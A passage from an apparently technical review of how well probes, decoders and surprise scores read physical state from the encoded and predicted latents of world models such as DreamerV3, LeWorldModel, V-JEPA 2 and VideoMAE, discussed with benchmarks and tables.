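The test episodes use random actions with occasional strong bursts, and they start from a wide range of positions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task, which probably contained few such movements once the agents became competent. LeWorldModel had an advantage because half of its 2,000 training episodes came from the same random policy as the test episodes. The ranking of the three models is therefore unreliable.

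The gap between images and states is harder to explain by the random actions, because the state versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 faced the same actions and their ten-step LRC on CartPole was above 95%. An encoder might still handle unfamiliar images worse than unfamiliar lists of numbers. Measuring LRC on the actions each agent chooses would settle this, and would also be closer to what an overseer reads.

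The other objection applies only to DreamerV3, whose rollouts contain random draws. Suppose that half the variance of a future latent is unpredictable and that the model has learned the correct distribution. A single imagined sample and the true latent each contain an independent random part, so the sample's expected LRC is $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. The average of many samples would score about 0.5. Testing single samples could therefore make a perfect model look useless.

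Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduce sampling noise by averaging the latents of 500 rollouts from the same start and using the probabilities of the discrete variables instead of sampled values. This removes nearly all the noise from the imagined latents. Some may remain in the encoded latents, which come from a single run of the model. But DreamerV3's state version also samples its latents and scored 95.2%, and on images TD-MPC2 scored lower than DreamerV3 even though its rollouts use no sampling. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

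Averaging makes the result less relevant to an overseer, because DreamerV3's policy learns from individual rollouts. If the pole falls left in one rollout and right in another, their average shows it upright. An overseer who reads a single rollout should expect larger errors than this LRC suggests.

### The Feedback World Model: predictions read as well as observations

An, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a much better result with robot arms in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*. Their world model helps steer a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise. The world model predicts the latent that will follow the next chunk of actions. After the robot carries out the chunk, the system compares the predicted latent with the encoded one and uses the difference to correct later predictions.

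Each world model learns from demonstrations of a single task. For Square, in which one arm fits a square nut over a peg, and Transport, which needs two arms, it used a fifth of the official demonstrations. An and colleagues fitted ridge probes on encoded latents from some episodes, tested them on others, and applied the same frozen probes to the model's predictions. These are the position errors in millimetres:

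| Position | Encoded latents | Imagined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Square, gripper | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Square, object | 25.3 | 21.9 |
| Transport, gripper of first arm | 64.6 | 55.9 |

The probes transferred with no apparent loss, but the horizon was short. The model makes one prediction per chunk and then gets a new observation, so errors can't build up over a long rollout. In the paper's experiments on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, observations are 0.75 seconds apart.

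The paper doesn't explain why the readings from predictions are more accurate than those from observations. In Cheung and He's terms, the excess error is negative, when even a perfect predictor would only reduce it to zero. Either the imagined latents must be easier to read than the real ones, or the two columns come from different samples.

Both are plausible. A predictor trained on squared error tends towards the average of the latents that could follow. This smooths out accidental details of single images that would disturb a probe. If the errors in the table are root mean squares, smoothing would have to remove about $\sqrt{29.6^2 - 25.8^2} \approx 14.5$ mm of noise from the gripper readings, on top of any error that the prediction adds. The predictor also receives the arm's joint positions and the coming actions, which give a lot of information about where the gripper will be. As for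 the samples, another table in the paper lists errors of 34 and 30 mm for the same probes on encoded latents in Square, instead of 29.6 and 25.3 mm, so the two tables evidently use different data or different measures of error.

The probes are also too coarse to reveal a moderate prediction error. The squares of independent errors add, so a prediction that was off by 10 mm would raise the object's error only from 25.3 to $\sqrt{25.3^2 + 10^2} \approx 27.2$ mm. A reading two or three centimetres off might show which side of a table a cup is on, but it couldn't show whether the cup is about to fall off the edge. Probes on features from an image classifier not trained on the robot tasks read the Square positions at least as well as probes on the model's own latents.

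Testing different actions from the same state provides better evidence that the predictions are useful. An and colleagues saved 200 simulator states with unfamiliar arm poses, tried eight actions from each, and used a frozen probe to read how far the gripper would move. The predicted and actual movements correlated at 0.81 in Square and 0.84 in Transport. Copying the current position would not produce these correlations, because the eight actions share a starting point. However, correlation does not measure errors of scale, so the predicted movements could all be too small.

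Predictions get worse when the arm starts in unfamiliar poses. With the correct actions, the latent error in Square was 0.0016 in one test, but it averaged 0.0162 from unfamiliar poses before any correction from feedback. The paper doesn't say which condition the errors in millimetres come from.

### When the probe is a suspect

In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for starting arrangements that lead to especially bad predictions. In their main experiment, LeWorldModel is given three frames of PushT and predicts three more, five simulator steps apart. A probe reads the last predicted latent, and the error is the squared difference between the probe's output and the simulator's state. Each run had 64 tries at searching 12,016 valid arrangements of the agent, block and goal. Their method found an arrangement above a high error threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared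 with 10.9% for random search. In a related experiment, failures tended to cluster: arrangements next to the worst ones had an average error of 1.25, compared with 0.55 for those next to randomly chosen ones.

Shi and colleagues describe the error as a failure of the complete pipeline from world model to readout, rather than of the predictor alone. On 48 held-out encoded latents, the probe's average error was 19.6 pixels for the agent's position and 8.9 pixels for the block's. They point out that this doesn't prove the probe is equally accurate on every imagined latent the search reaches. Because the search selects for the largest total error, it will pick out arrangements where the probe misreads a good prediction as readily as those where the prediction is bad.

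In one TwoRoom case, moving only the agent's starting point raised the error of the predicted positions from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's error on encoded latents rose only from 1.13 to 1.66. The probe could therefore read the position from the encoded latents, but it might still have misread the imagined ones. Shi and colleagues also matched each imagined latent to the most similar real frame. After the first few steps, the matches stopped advancing and kept returning almost the same early frame. This suggests that the model wrongly predicted a standstill and the probe read that prediction correctly. Searches on DINO-WM also found bad arrangements without using a probe, by measuring error directly in the model's image features.

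Whatever the cause, these readings worked poorly for planning in PushT. In the worst arrangements, ranking candidate plans by their decoded predictions left the block 10% farther from the goal than it had started, while ranking them with the simulator moved it 34% of the way there. In randomly chosen arrangements the figures were 4.5% and 37%, so the pipeline ranked plans poorly in ordinary situations too.

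Shah and Shrestha provide the most direct evidence of a fault in the readout, with their forecasts of a chaotic system. Their method, Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction, adds a loss on decoded rollouts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RDR}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert D(\hat z_{t+k}) - u_{t+k} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $u$ is the true physical field, and the rollout lasts $K = 128$ steps. In the main comparison, forecasts stayed accurate for 6.97 time units with the new loss, up from 3.87 without it, and the loss added no parameters.

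The new loss also improved the predictions, so only the earlier comparison, made at equal distances between imagined and encoded latents, is evidence about the decoder. On a scale where unrelated states are 1 apart, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.28 at a distance of 0.3, but only from 0.52 to 0.47 at 0.4. The results were consistent across all three training runs.

The standard decoder therefore seems to misread some imagined latents, but the comparison isn't conclusive. Two latents can be equally far from the truth in different directions, and some directions affect the decoded field more than others. The decoder also learns from the true future, so like a refitted probe it can learn to correct the predictor's consistent mistakes. Retraining only the decoder on rollouts from a frozen model would show how much the decoder contributes by itself. The benefit may not carry over to control. On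 pendulum and CartPole tasks with less training data, most of the advantage disappeared once both versions had the same number of training steps.

A simpler check is to decode encoded and imagined latents side by side. *Mind the Gap* did this for its hierarchical LeWorldModel, in which an added predictor jumps several steps ahead at once. The average squared pixel error was 0.0040 for encoded latents and 0.0097 for predicted ones. Structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, fell only from 0.991 to 0.983. The decoder was trained first on encoded latents alone, then on predicted ones as well, so it is partly a refitted probe. The results show that predicted latents keep most of the visible scene, but they give little evidence of how well a decoder fitted only on encoded latents would decode predicted ones.

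Such comparisons can also show that an error doesn't come from the predictor. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, the rotation of the PushT block was also blurred in decoded observed frames, where prediction can't have caused it.

*LePlanner* (2026), which also decodes LeWorldModel-style latents into images, reports how far each of its decoders can be trusted. The TwoRoom decoder reproduces new episodes almost perfectly, so the paper treats errors in its images as errors of the world model. The PushT decoder is only 3.7 times better than always drawing the average image. According to the paper, that is enough to locate the block, but blur in the images is not evidence about the world model. Both decoders were checked on encoded latents rather than imagined ones, so even the TwoRoom decoder could misread an unusual imagined latent.

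Some researchers avoid the problem by fitting the probe on predictions. *LeHami* (2026) mainly reports a nearest-neighbour probe, which takes its answer from the most similar latents in its training data. The paper fits this probe on the predictor's first output and applies it to longer rollouts. It also computes the ratio of the imagined latents' spread to that of the encoded ones. A ratio below 1 means the rollouts are contracting, so different futures may be becoming hard to tell apart.

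*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to a model that controls a small drone. The probe has a simple model of motion built in and is trained to read positions and velocities from frozen rollouts. The controller then plans with these readings. Such a probe may correct the predictor's consistent errors, but the controller uses the corrected readings too, so an overseer who sees them knows which positions and velocities the plan is based on.

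### Horizon, variable and model type

LRC falls as the horizon grows, at rates that vary widely with the model and its inputs. Between 10 and 30 steps of CartPole, it fell from 97.4% to 83.4% for the state version of TD-MPC2 and from 95.2% to 81.9% for the state version of DreamerV3. When the models received one image at a time plus the true velocity, TD-MPC2's LRC fell from 79.5% to 5.0%, while LeWorldModel's fell only from 99.3% to 94.4%. TD-MPC2 still earned a reward of 865 in that condition, so an overseer could not have told from the reward that its longer rollouts were unreadable.

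How fast errors grow in the task matters more than the number of steps. A horizon that is safe for reading the state of a cup on a table may be much too long for a cup that is tipping over. In the earlier example, where an error of 1° grows by 10% per step, the error reaches 10° after about 24 steps, and halving the initial error adds only seven more. In TwoRoom, where nothing is unstable, Singh found that after 75 environment steps LeWorldModel's rollouts were still far better than assuming no movement.

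Position is the best candidate for transfer because it is easy to read from encoded latents, and position probes also worked on predicted latents over one action chunk. Velocity readings are less accurate from the start, and their errors later appear in the positions too. None of these transfer tests covers an object irrelevant to the task, such as a bystander or a vase, so good results for a gripper don't show whether a probe could follow such an object through a rollout.

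How well a model will transfer can't be predicted from the training loss alone. TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel both learn to match the next encoded latent, yet their image versions were at opposite ends of the LRC table. The training data may explain part of this difference. In DreamerV3, rollouts can also drift towards familiar latents, where a probe works normally but the future it decodes is wrong.

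The source of the actions also matters. The LRC tests used recorded actions, whereas an overseer reads plans that an optimiser has selected. *Mind the Gap* compared the two cases in PushT over two consecutive predictions. With recorded actions, the latent error was 0.081 for the first prediction and 0.216 for the second. With actions chosen by the planner, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The planner's final latent nearly matched the goal, but the one before it was far from the recorded path. A different route could explain part of that distance, but the decoded intermediate states were diffuse, and the robot often failed to reach them. A planner that rewards closeness to the goal will tend to select predictions that are wrongly close to it. Even a probe that read the final latent of such a plan correctly would therefore indicate success.

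## V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders: where physical information appears

V-JEPA and VideoMAE learn from large collections of ordinary video, such as sports clips and cooking tutorials. Their latents therefore have to cover many more kinds of scene than those of the planners in the control experiments, which mostly learned from recordings of a single task. Both are deep stacks of transformer layers, and a probe can read the activations of any layer. Researchers have used them to study whether a model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones, and from which layers a probe can read an object's motion.

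### Two ways to fill in a video

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which learns only by predicting latents. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the procedure. A clip of 16 frames lasts about three seconds, and the model cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. Training hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip. The encoder $f_\theta$ processes the visible patches $V_{\text{vis}}$, and the predictor $p_\phi$ outputs latents for the hidden ones. The loss is

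$$\mathcal L = \lVert p_\phi(f_\theta(V_{\text{vis}})) - f_{\bar\theta}(V)_{\text{hid}} \rVert_1 ,$$

where $f_{\bar\theta}$ is V-JEPA's slowly updated second encoder, which processes the full clip $V$. The update after each training step is

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta .$$

The value of $\alpha$ starts at 0.998 and rises to 1. At 0.998, the target encoder is roughly an average over the last 500 steps.

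Unlike V-JEPA, VideoMAE reconstructs pixels. Its encoder receives only the visible patches, and a small decoder fills in the rest, with a squared error on normalised pixel values. *VideoMAE* (2022) explains that neighbouring frames are so similar that a model could copy a missing patch from the next frame, so training hides the same positions in every frame. It hides 90% of the patches, according to *MAE-DFER* (2023), which builds on VideoMAE to recognise facial expressions.

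### Surprise on IntPhys and InfLevel

Developmental psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure which one the infants look at longer. IntPhys applies the same idea to models, using pairs of simulated clips that match except for one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out in one clip but never reappears in the other. The clips test the principles that objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. InfLevel uses filmed scenes to test permanence, gravity and solidity.

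Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the first $C$ frames of a window and had it predict latents for the next $M$. Surprise is the distance between these imagined latents and the encoded ones:

$$S_t = \lVert p_\phi(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})) - f_{\bar\theta}(V_{t:t+C+M})_{\text{future}} \rVert_1 .$$

A pair counts as correct if the impossible clip has the higher average surprise. The test requires no probe or further training. V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, 62% on InfLevel and 66% on GRASP, a larger simulated benchmark. Untrained networks were near chance, and VideoMAE-v2 was only marginally better.

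These are best-case scores, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that worked best for each property. In tests with a smaller V-JEPA, scores for object permanence were well above those of untrained networks on all three benchmarks, but scores for solidity and collisions were not significantly higher. InfLevel's gravity and solidity tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time and can't use that clip, so its 62% score partly reflects a lack of memory.

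Comparing clips in pairs also makes the task much easier. In the permanence clips, average surprise was about 0.56, and it was only about 0.008 higher for the impossible clip than for its partner. Surprise varied more than that among possible clips (standard deviation 0.016) because some scenes are harder to predict than others. On IntPhys's private test set, V-JEPA misjudged 0.3% of permanence pairs. When the clips were unpaired and scored by their peak surprise, it ranked a possible clip as more surprising than an impossible one 19% of the time, compared with 24% for people. The unpaired result is more relevant to overseeing a robot, because the overseer has no matching clip for comparison.

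### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer occlusions. Like IntPhys, it groups clips in fours. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by always giving one movement a higher surprise score.

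| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The held-out set has 172 pairs, so guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 4 points. V-JEPA 2's result is less than two standard errors above 50%. Cosmos is a video generator that predicts in the compressed code of an autoencoder trained to reproduce pixels. Its 85.4% on IntPhys suggests that a model can do well on that benchmark without V-JEPA's kind of training.

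More training video doesn't seem to help much. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested three V-JEPA models and a VideoMAE on IntPhys 2. The models' training data ranged from 128 hours of tutorials to more than a million hours of mixed video, but all four scored between 50% and 54%.

Bordes and colleagues suggest that the heavier demand on short-term memory is one reason for the low scores. The scores alone can't show whether the model forgot the hidden object or never represented it well. (The next section looks at what V-JEPA 2's predictor keeps of hidden objects.)

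### How surprise and probes differ as evidence

A surprise score tests the predictor without labels, but it is a single number that can have several causes. A high score could come from an impossible event or from a scene that is hard to predict. A low score could mean that the predictor correctly predicted the event, or that neither the predicted nor the actual latent represents the object involved. A probe for physical plausibility, which classifies clips as possible or impossible, needs labelled examples and usually reads latents of the complete clip. It can show that the latents contain information about an anomaly after it happened, but not that the predictor had predicted a different outcome.

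Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, show how badly surprise can mislead. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. At platform height it either stopped or kept falling:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

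V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. The model would therefore seem to understand support in a test that used only the opening, but not in one that used only the platform. A single threshold for flagging impossible events, fitted on separate scenes, correctly classified 80.7% of clips with the opening but only 27.1% of those with the platform. It flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible.

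They also fitted linear probes to IntPhys 2 clips in four colour and brightness versions. The probe classified 57.9% of clips correctly from V-JEPA 2's latents and 49.2% from VideoMAE-v2's, while simple colour and frame-difference statistics gave 50.0%. On the unaltered clips alone, V-JEPA 2's latents gave 54.8%, not clearly better than the 51.8% from the simple statistics. So the linear evidence that these latents encode plausibility is also weak.

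A surprise score can be right because of an irrelevant part of the picture. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared surprise over the whole frame with surprise in the patches where the possible and impossible clips differ. For an early checkpoint of a small V-JEPA trained on videos from infants' head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-frame score was right, so the correct answer came from outside the relevant patches. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed equally often before any training, so high agreement doesn't show that the model has learned the physics.

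### A sharp rise a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues used IntPhys clips to fit a separate plausibility probe to each layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and several of VideoMAE-v2. In every V-JEPA 2 model, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The rise came at the same depth for permanence, shape and continuity. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones didn't show it reliably.

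A probe can separate possible from impossible events using the middle layers of the largest VideoMAE-v2 encoder, even though VideoMAE-v2 scores little better than chance when its pixel error is used to measure surprise. Pixel error may therefore be a poor measure of plausibility even when the encoder holds relevant information. This complicates Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that predicting in a learned latent space is the key to intuitive physics.

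Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball rolling across a floor in one of eight directions, at one of seven speeds, to find out which physical quantities appear at this depth. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. The direction probe predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, which avoids the jump between 360° and 0°.

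The early layers contain traces of the ball's direction, but in a form that depends on where the ball is. A probe trained on one half of the frame in these layers did poorly on the other half. From about layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2, probes transferred much better between halves, and single patches began to contain enough information to read the direction.

Acceleration was readable about as early as speed, and the paper concludes that the encoder doesn't need to compute velocity first, but the test clips can't establish this. In the acceleration clips, the ball always starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate $a$ for the same time $T$, so its final speed is $aT$ and the distance it covers is $aT^2/2$. A probe that reads either quantity also gives the acceleration after rescaling. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate acceleration from final speed and distance.

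The results are much weaker for scenes with several objects, which an overseer would usually face. On CLEVRER's collision videos, probes for individual objects showed a similar rise a third of the way through the encoder, but the average R² for velocity peaked at roughly 0.2 or less, whereas the R² for a single ball's direction reached 0.97. These probes were linear, so a stronger one might do better. Spreading direction across many patches makes it easy to read for one ball, but may make it harder to tell which direction belongs to which object when there are several.

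### Are there compact physical variables?

Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 doesn't work like a physics engine, which stores quantities such as velocity in a few numbers and uses them for every calculation. They base this on the number of dimensions each reading uses and the lack of overlap between readings. If the encoder did work like a physics engine, an overseer could look for one small set of coordinates per variable.

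They measured the dimensions by fitting a linear probe, removing the directions it used from the latents, and fitting another:

$$X \leftarrow X - XQQ^\top .$$

The rows of $X$ are latents, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's weights. They repeated this until new probes failed. At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, where latents have 1,024 coordinates, the direction probes together covered 136 dimensions and the plausibility probes 15. The share of the plausibility subspace that lies inside the direction subspace is

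$$\frac{\lVert Q_{\text{dir}}^\top Q_{\text{plaus}} \rVert_F^2}{15} = 0.129 .$$

A random subspace of 136 dimensions would contain $136/1024 = 0.133$ of the 15-dimensional plausibility subspace, so the overlap is no greater than chance. If just one of the plausibility dimensions lay entirely inside the direction subspace, the expected share would be $(1 + 14 \times 0.133)/15 \approx 0.19$.

This result doesn't rule out the reuse of direction in plausibility judgements, although the paper concludes that it does. A physics engine could produce the same result. Suppose a program stores a ball's velocity, uses it to predict the ball's next position, and sets a warning flag if the ball turns up elsewhere. The flag depends on the velocity but is stored separately, so the two don't overlap. Some IntPhys violations also have little to do with direction, since a ball that vanishes or a cube that turns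 into a cone is impossible whichever way it was moving.

Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence. Joseph and colleagues stopped patches in the layers around the transition from attending to nearby patches, then measured what probes could read:

| Attention removed | Direction, R² | Plausibility, accuracy | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
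| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Near in both space (3 patches) and time (1 step) | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

They conclude that both readings depend on local attention, while recognising objects in still images mostly doesn't. Removing attention to nearby time steps reduced plausibility to chance, although direction was still readable. The combined restriction nearly eliminated the direction reading but left plausibility above chance, so the plausibility probe can't rely entirely on direction. If the researchers kept the original probes, some of the drop could have occurred because those probes read the altered latents badly. Refitting the probes would check this.

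The last piece of evidence is from steering, or editing the latents so that they encode a different direction. For clips in each of the eight directions, the researchers moved the latents towards 90° and checked the result with a probe not used in the edit. Before the edit, this probe's readings were on average 83° from the target. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left an error above 50°, and using 20 probes reduced it to 12°.

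This result is evidence against the encoder storing the ball's direction in a single coordinate or pair of coordinates, but it doesn't show that the code is complicated. If the encoder held 20 copies of the same angle and a probe averaged them, changing one copy would shift the probe's output by only a twentieth as much. The experiment also measured only another probe's output, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would predict a different motion.

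This redundancy helps a probe read encoded latents, because the probe can average out noise across the copies. On imagined latents, it could cause the problem in the two-coordinate example at the start if the predictor preserves some copies better than others.

Compact variables could still exist in a nonlinear form, or in the predictor, which these experiments didn't probe. Joseph and colleagues limit their conclusions to encoders trained with masking and note that results from videos of rolling balls may not generalize to natural video.

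### The choice of probe changes the ranking

Punzo and colleagues ran the comparison of linear, MLP and attentive probes mentioned at the start on encoders from both families. They used IntPhys 2 as well as the near-identical pairs of clips, which come from a benchmark called Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). (They also tested a video diffusion model, which belongs to a later section.) For IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score as more plausible than both impossible ones. A random ranking would achieve this in one scene out of six. The table gives the percentage of scenes or pairs that each probe got right at its best layer:

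| Encoder | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, MLP | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |

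On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE ranks last with a linear probe and first with an attentive probe, while VideoMAE-v2 drops from first to joint last. On MVP, V-JEPA leads VideoMAE by 12 points with a linear probe, 23 with an MLP and only 3 with an attentive probe. Someone who used only linear probes would conclude that V-JEPA represents physics much better than VideoMAE. With attentive probes, both encoders seem to contain most of the information the task requires.

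The IntPhys 2 rankings are uncertain because the test set has only 51 scenes. VideoMAE's 8-point lead over V-JEPA 2 with attentive probes amounts to four scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 12 points across probe training runs. MVP has 989 test pairs, so its results are more stable.

High scores on MVP may also exaggerate how well the probes would work in new settings. About 55% of the clip pairs come from InfLevel and 41% from GRASP, and neither benchmark has diverse scenes. An attentive probe trained on thousands of these pairs could learn cues specific to the way each test was built. Garrido and colleagues found that even untrained networks could exploit such cues in GRASP. Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a probe relies on these cues, because it also breaks the link between the cues and the right answers. A fairer test would train the probe on one benchmark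 and apply it to another.

In the frame-order control on IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames didn't change V-JEPA 2.1's scores with either linear or attentive probes, but repeating a single frame reduced them sharply. These probes evidently need several frames but not their order, so they may respond to something like an object that appears in some frames and not others. That could be enough to detect a disappearance, but these scores are not evidence that the latent encodes how the object was moving.

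Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, sorted V-JEPA 2's latents into eight groups without using labels. The groups were statistically related to contrasts between types of action, but shared at most 0.117 bits of information with them, out of a possible 1 bit for a two-way contrast. The actions are only proxies for physical properties such as grasp angle, so differences between the scenes could explain even this weak relation.

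### Choosing a layer

Joseph and colleagues' results mean that a probe on the final layer can miss information that a middle layer holds, so an overseer whose final-layer probe fails should try earlier layers before concluding that the encoder has lost the variable. For example, *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) found that contact forces were hard to read from V-JEPA's final layer. A more powerful, attentive probe raised the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.44, and the R² during contact from −0.14 to 0.07. This comparison doesn't show whether the forces would be easier to read from another layer.

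The best layer to probe depends on the encoder, the property and the probe, and it isn't always in the middle. Punzo and colleagues tested four depths per encoder. On MVP, all three kinds of probe worked best on the final layer of V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, the attentive probe worked best halfway through the original V-JEPA and at the end of V-JEPA 2. The layer therefore has to be chosen on validation data and then tested on separate clips.

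A probe fitted on a middle layer of V-JEPA works on latents encoded from recorded video, but it can't be transferred to imagined latents, the ones the model predicts. V-JEPA's predictor learns to match the output of the target encoder, so it produces only final-layer latents.

One solution is to train a new predictor for the layer that the probe reads. Joseph and colleagues did this for every layer of the smallest V-JEPA 2 and measured surprise on IntPhys. Predictors trained on layers from the middle third did best. A predictor trained on the first layer also did well, even though plausibility probes had failed there. It probably did well because the predictor has its own layers, which can do some of the missing computation. Joseph and colleagues didn't fit probes to the predictors' outputs, so it remains open whether the predicted middle-layer latents would be as readable as the encoded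 ones.

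## V-JEPA 2's predictor and hidden objects

V-JEPA 2's low scores on IntPhys 2 could come from its encoder representing hidden objects badly or from its predictor losing them. To distinguish these, Xie and Alanwar read the predictor's output for the exact place where the object should be. They tested three released sizes of the model (ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest) with all weights frozen.

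### Two versions of one scene

In the rendered clips, a ball rolls along a row at constant speed, sometimes with rectangles drifting above it. Halfway through, each clip splits into two versions, one in which the ball rolls on and one in which it vanishes. After the split, the versions differ only in the strip along which the ball travels. In another set of clips the ball stops just before the split, so a model only has to retain its last position.

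From the split onwards, the researchers remove the strip's patches from the encoder's input, and the predictor fills in latents $\hat z$ for them. Nothing in the picture covers the ball. It is hidden only in the sense that the model doesn't receive those patches. Both versions therefore give the model the same input and lead to the same prediction. The researchers then encode each complete version, which provides two reference latents, and compute

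$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}.$$

If $e$ is positive, the prediction is closer to the version with the ball, and the scene counts as "present". Each result is the share of 60 scenes that count as present. The scenes combine four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random seeds. The researchers repeat this for every two-frame slot (0.27 seconds), using only patches around the ball's expected position.

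A model without memory would probably fill the gap with background, so 50% isn't a useful baseline. The never-shown control uses the same mask on a clip that never contains a ball. In the exit control, a ball rolls out of the frame just as the masking starts, so the model's recent input includes a ball, but the strip should not contain one. Xie and Alanwar also scored a simple copy of the encoder's latents from the last slot in which the strip was visible.

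In another test, an opaque box closes over the ball, stays still or moves along the row, and opens after 0.53 to 2.93 seconds. The predictor has to predict what is inside the box at the moment it opens.

### How soon the ball disappears

The table gives the percentage of scenes that count as present for ViT-H. The last row for each kind of ball is a transfer test with a linear probe.

| Ball | What is scored | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
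|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Prediction | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving | Prediction, ball never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving | Copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Moving | Prediction, transferred probe | 68 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary | Prediction | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary | Prediction, ball never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary | Copy of the last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
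| Stationary | Prediction, transferred probe | 100 | 50 | 2 | 58 | 18 |

The moving ball is gone from the prediction after one slot. The other model sizes do no better. From 0 to 0.27 seconds, the share of scenes in which the prediction retains the ball falls from 58% to 0% for ViT-L and from 98% to 17% for ViT-g. The ball's size also makes little difference. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H retains a stationary ball in 41% of scenes on average, compared with 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. Copying the last view would have scored 97% or 98% over the same period, so the predictor's output is a worse guide to the ball's location than its recent input.

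Boxes are even harder. ViT-H's prediction contains the ball in 5% of scenes when a moving box opens after 0.53 seconds, and in none when it opens after two seconds. With a stationary box, the share is between 3% and 17%.

### What the encoder and the probes show

The encoder does represent the ball. A linear probe on its latents detects the ball with 100% accuracy, even at a radius of four pixels, but this is an easy test because the ball is in plain view. The closed box is a better test because it hides the ball. A linear probe on the box's own patches still detects whether the ball is inside with 91–100% accuracy, up to 3.5 seconds after the box closes.

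That doesn't amount to a lasting memory, because the encoder processes the whole 32-frame window at once, so the patches of the closed box can draw on earlier frames in which the ball went in. The test doesn't show what happens once those frames drop out of the window. The information is also much coarser on footage of real rooms. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict the direction of objects that had left a moving camera's view. With V-JEPA 2's latents, the probe was off by 45° on average. In a separate comparison, giving the encoder the earlier frames as well as the current one reduced the error by about 10°.

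Xie and Alanwar ran the transfer test with boxes by fitting a probe on encoded latents of the opened box, with and without the ball. The probe was almost perfect on held-out encoded latents. On the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays. They then fitted a new probe on the predictor's output to distinguish clips where the ball went into the box from clips where no ball appeared or the ball left the frame. This probe was 99–100% accurate at every delay.

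So the information reaches the predictor and affects its output, but the output doesn't resemble an encoded latent of a box with a ball in it. The predictor may represent the ball in a different form, or it may predict an empty box while its output also carries some irrelevant information from the earlier frames. The refitted probe's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the clips it separates already look different before the box closes. Any effect of that difference on the output would be enough for the probe to succeed, even if the effect were unrelated to the box's contents.

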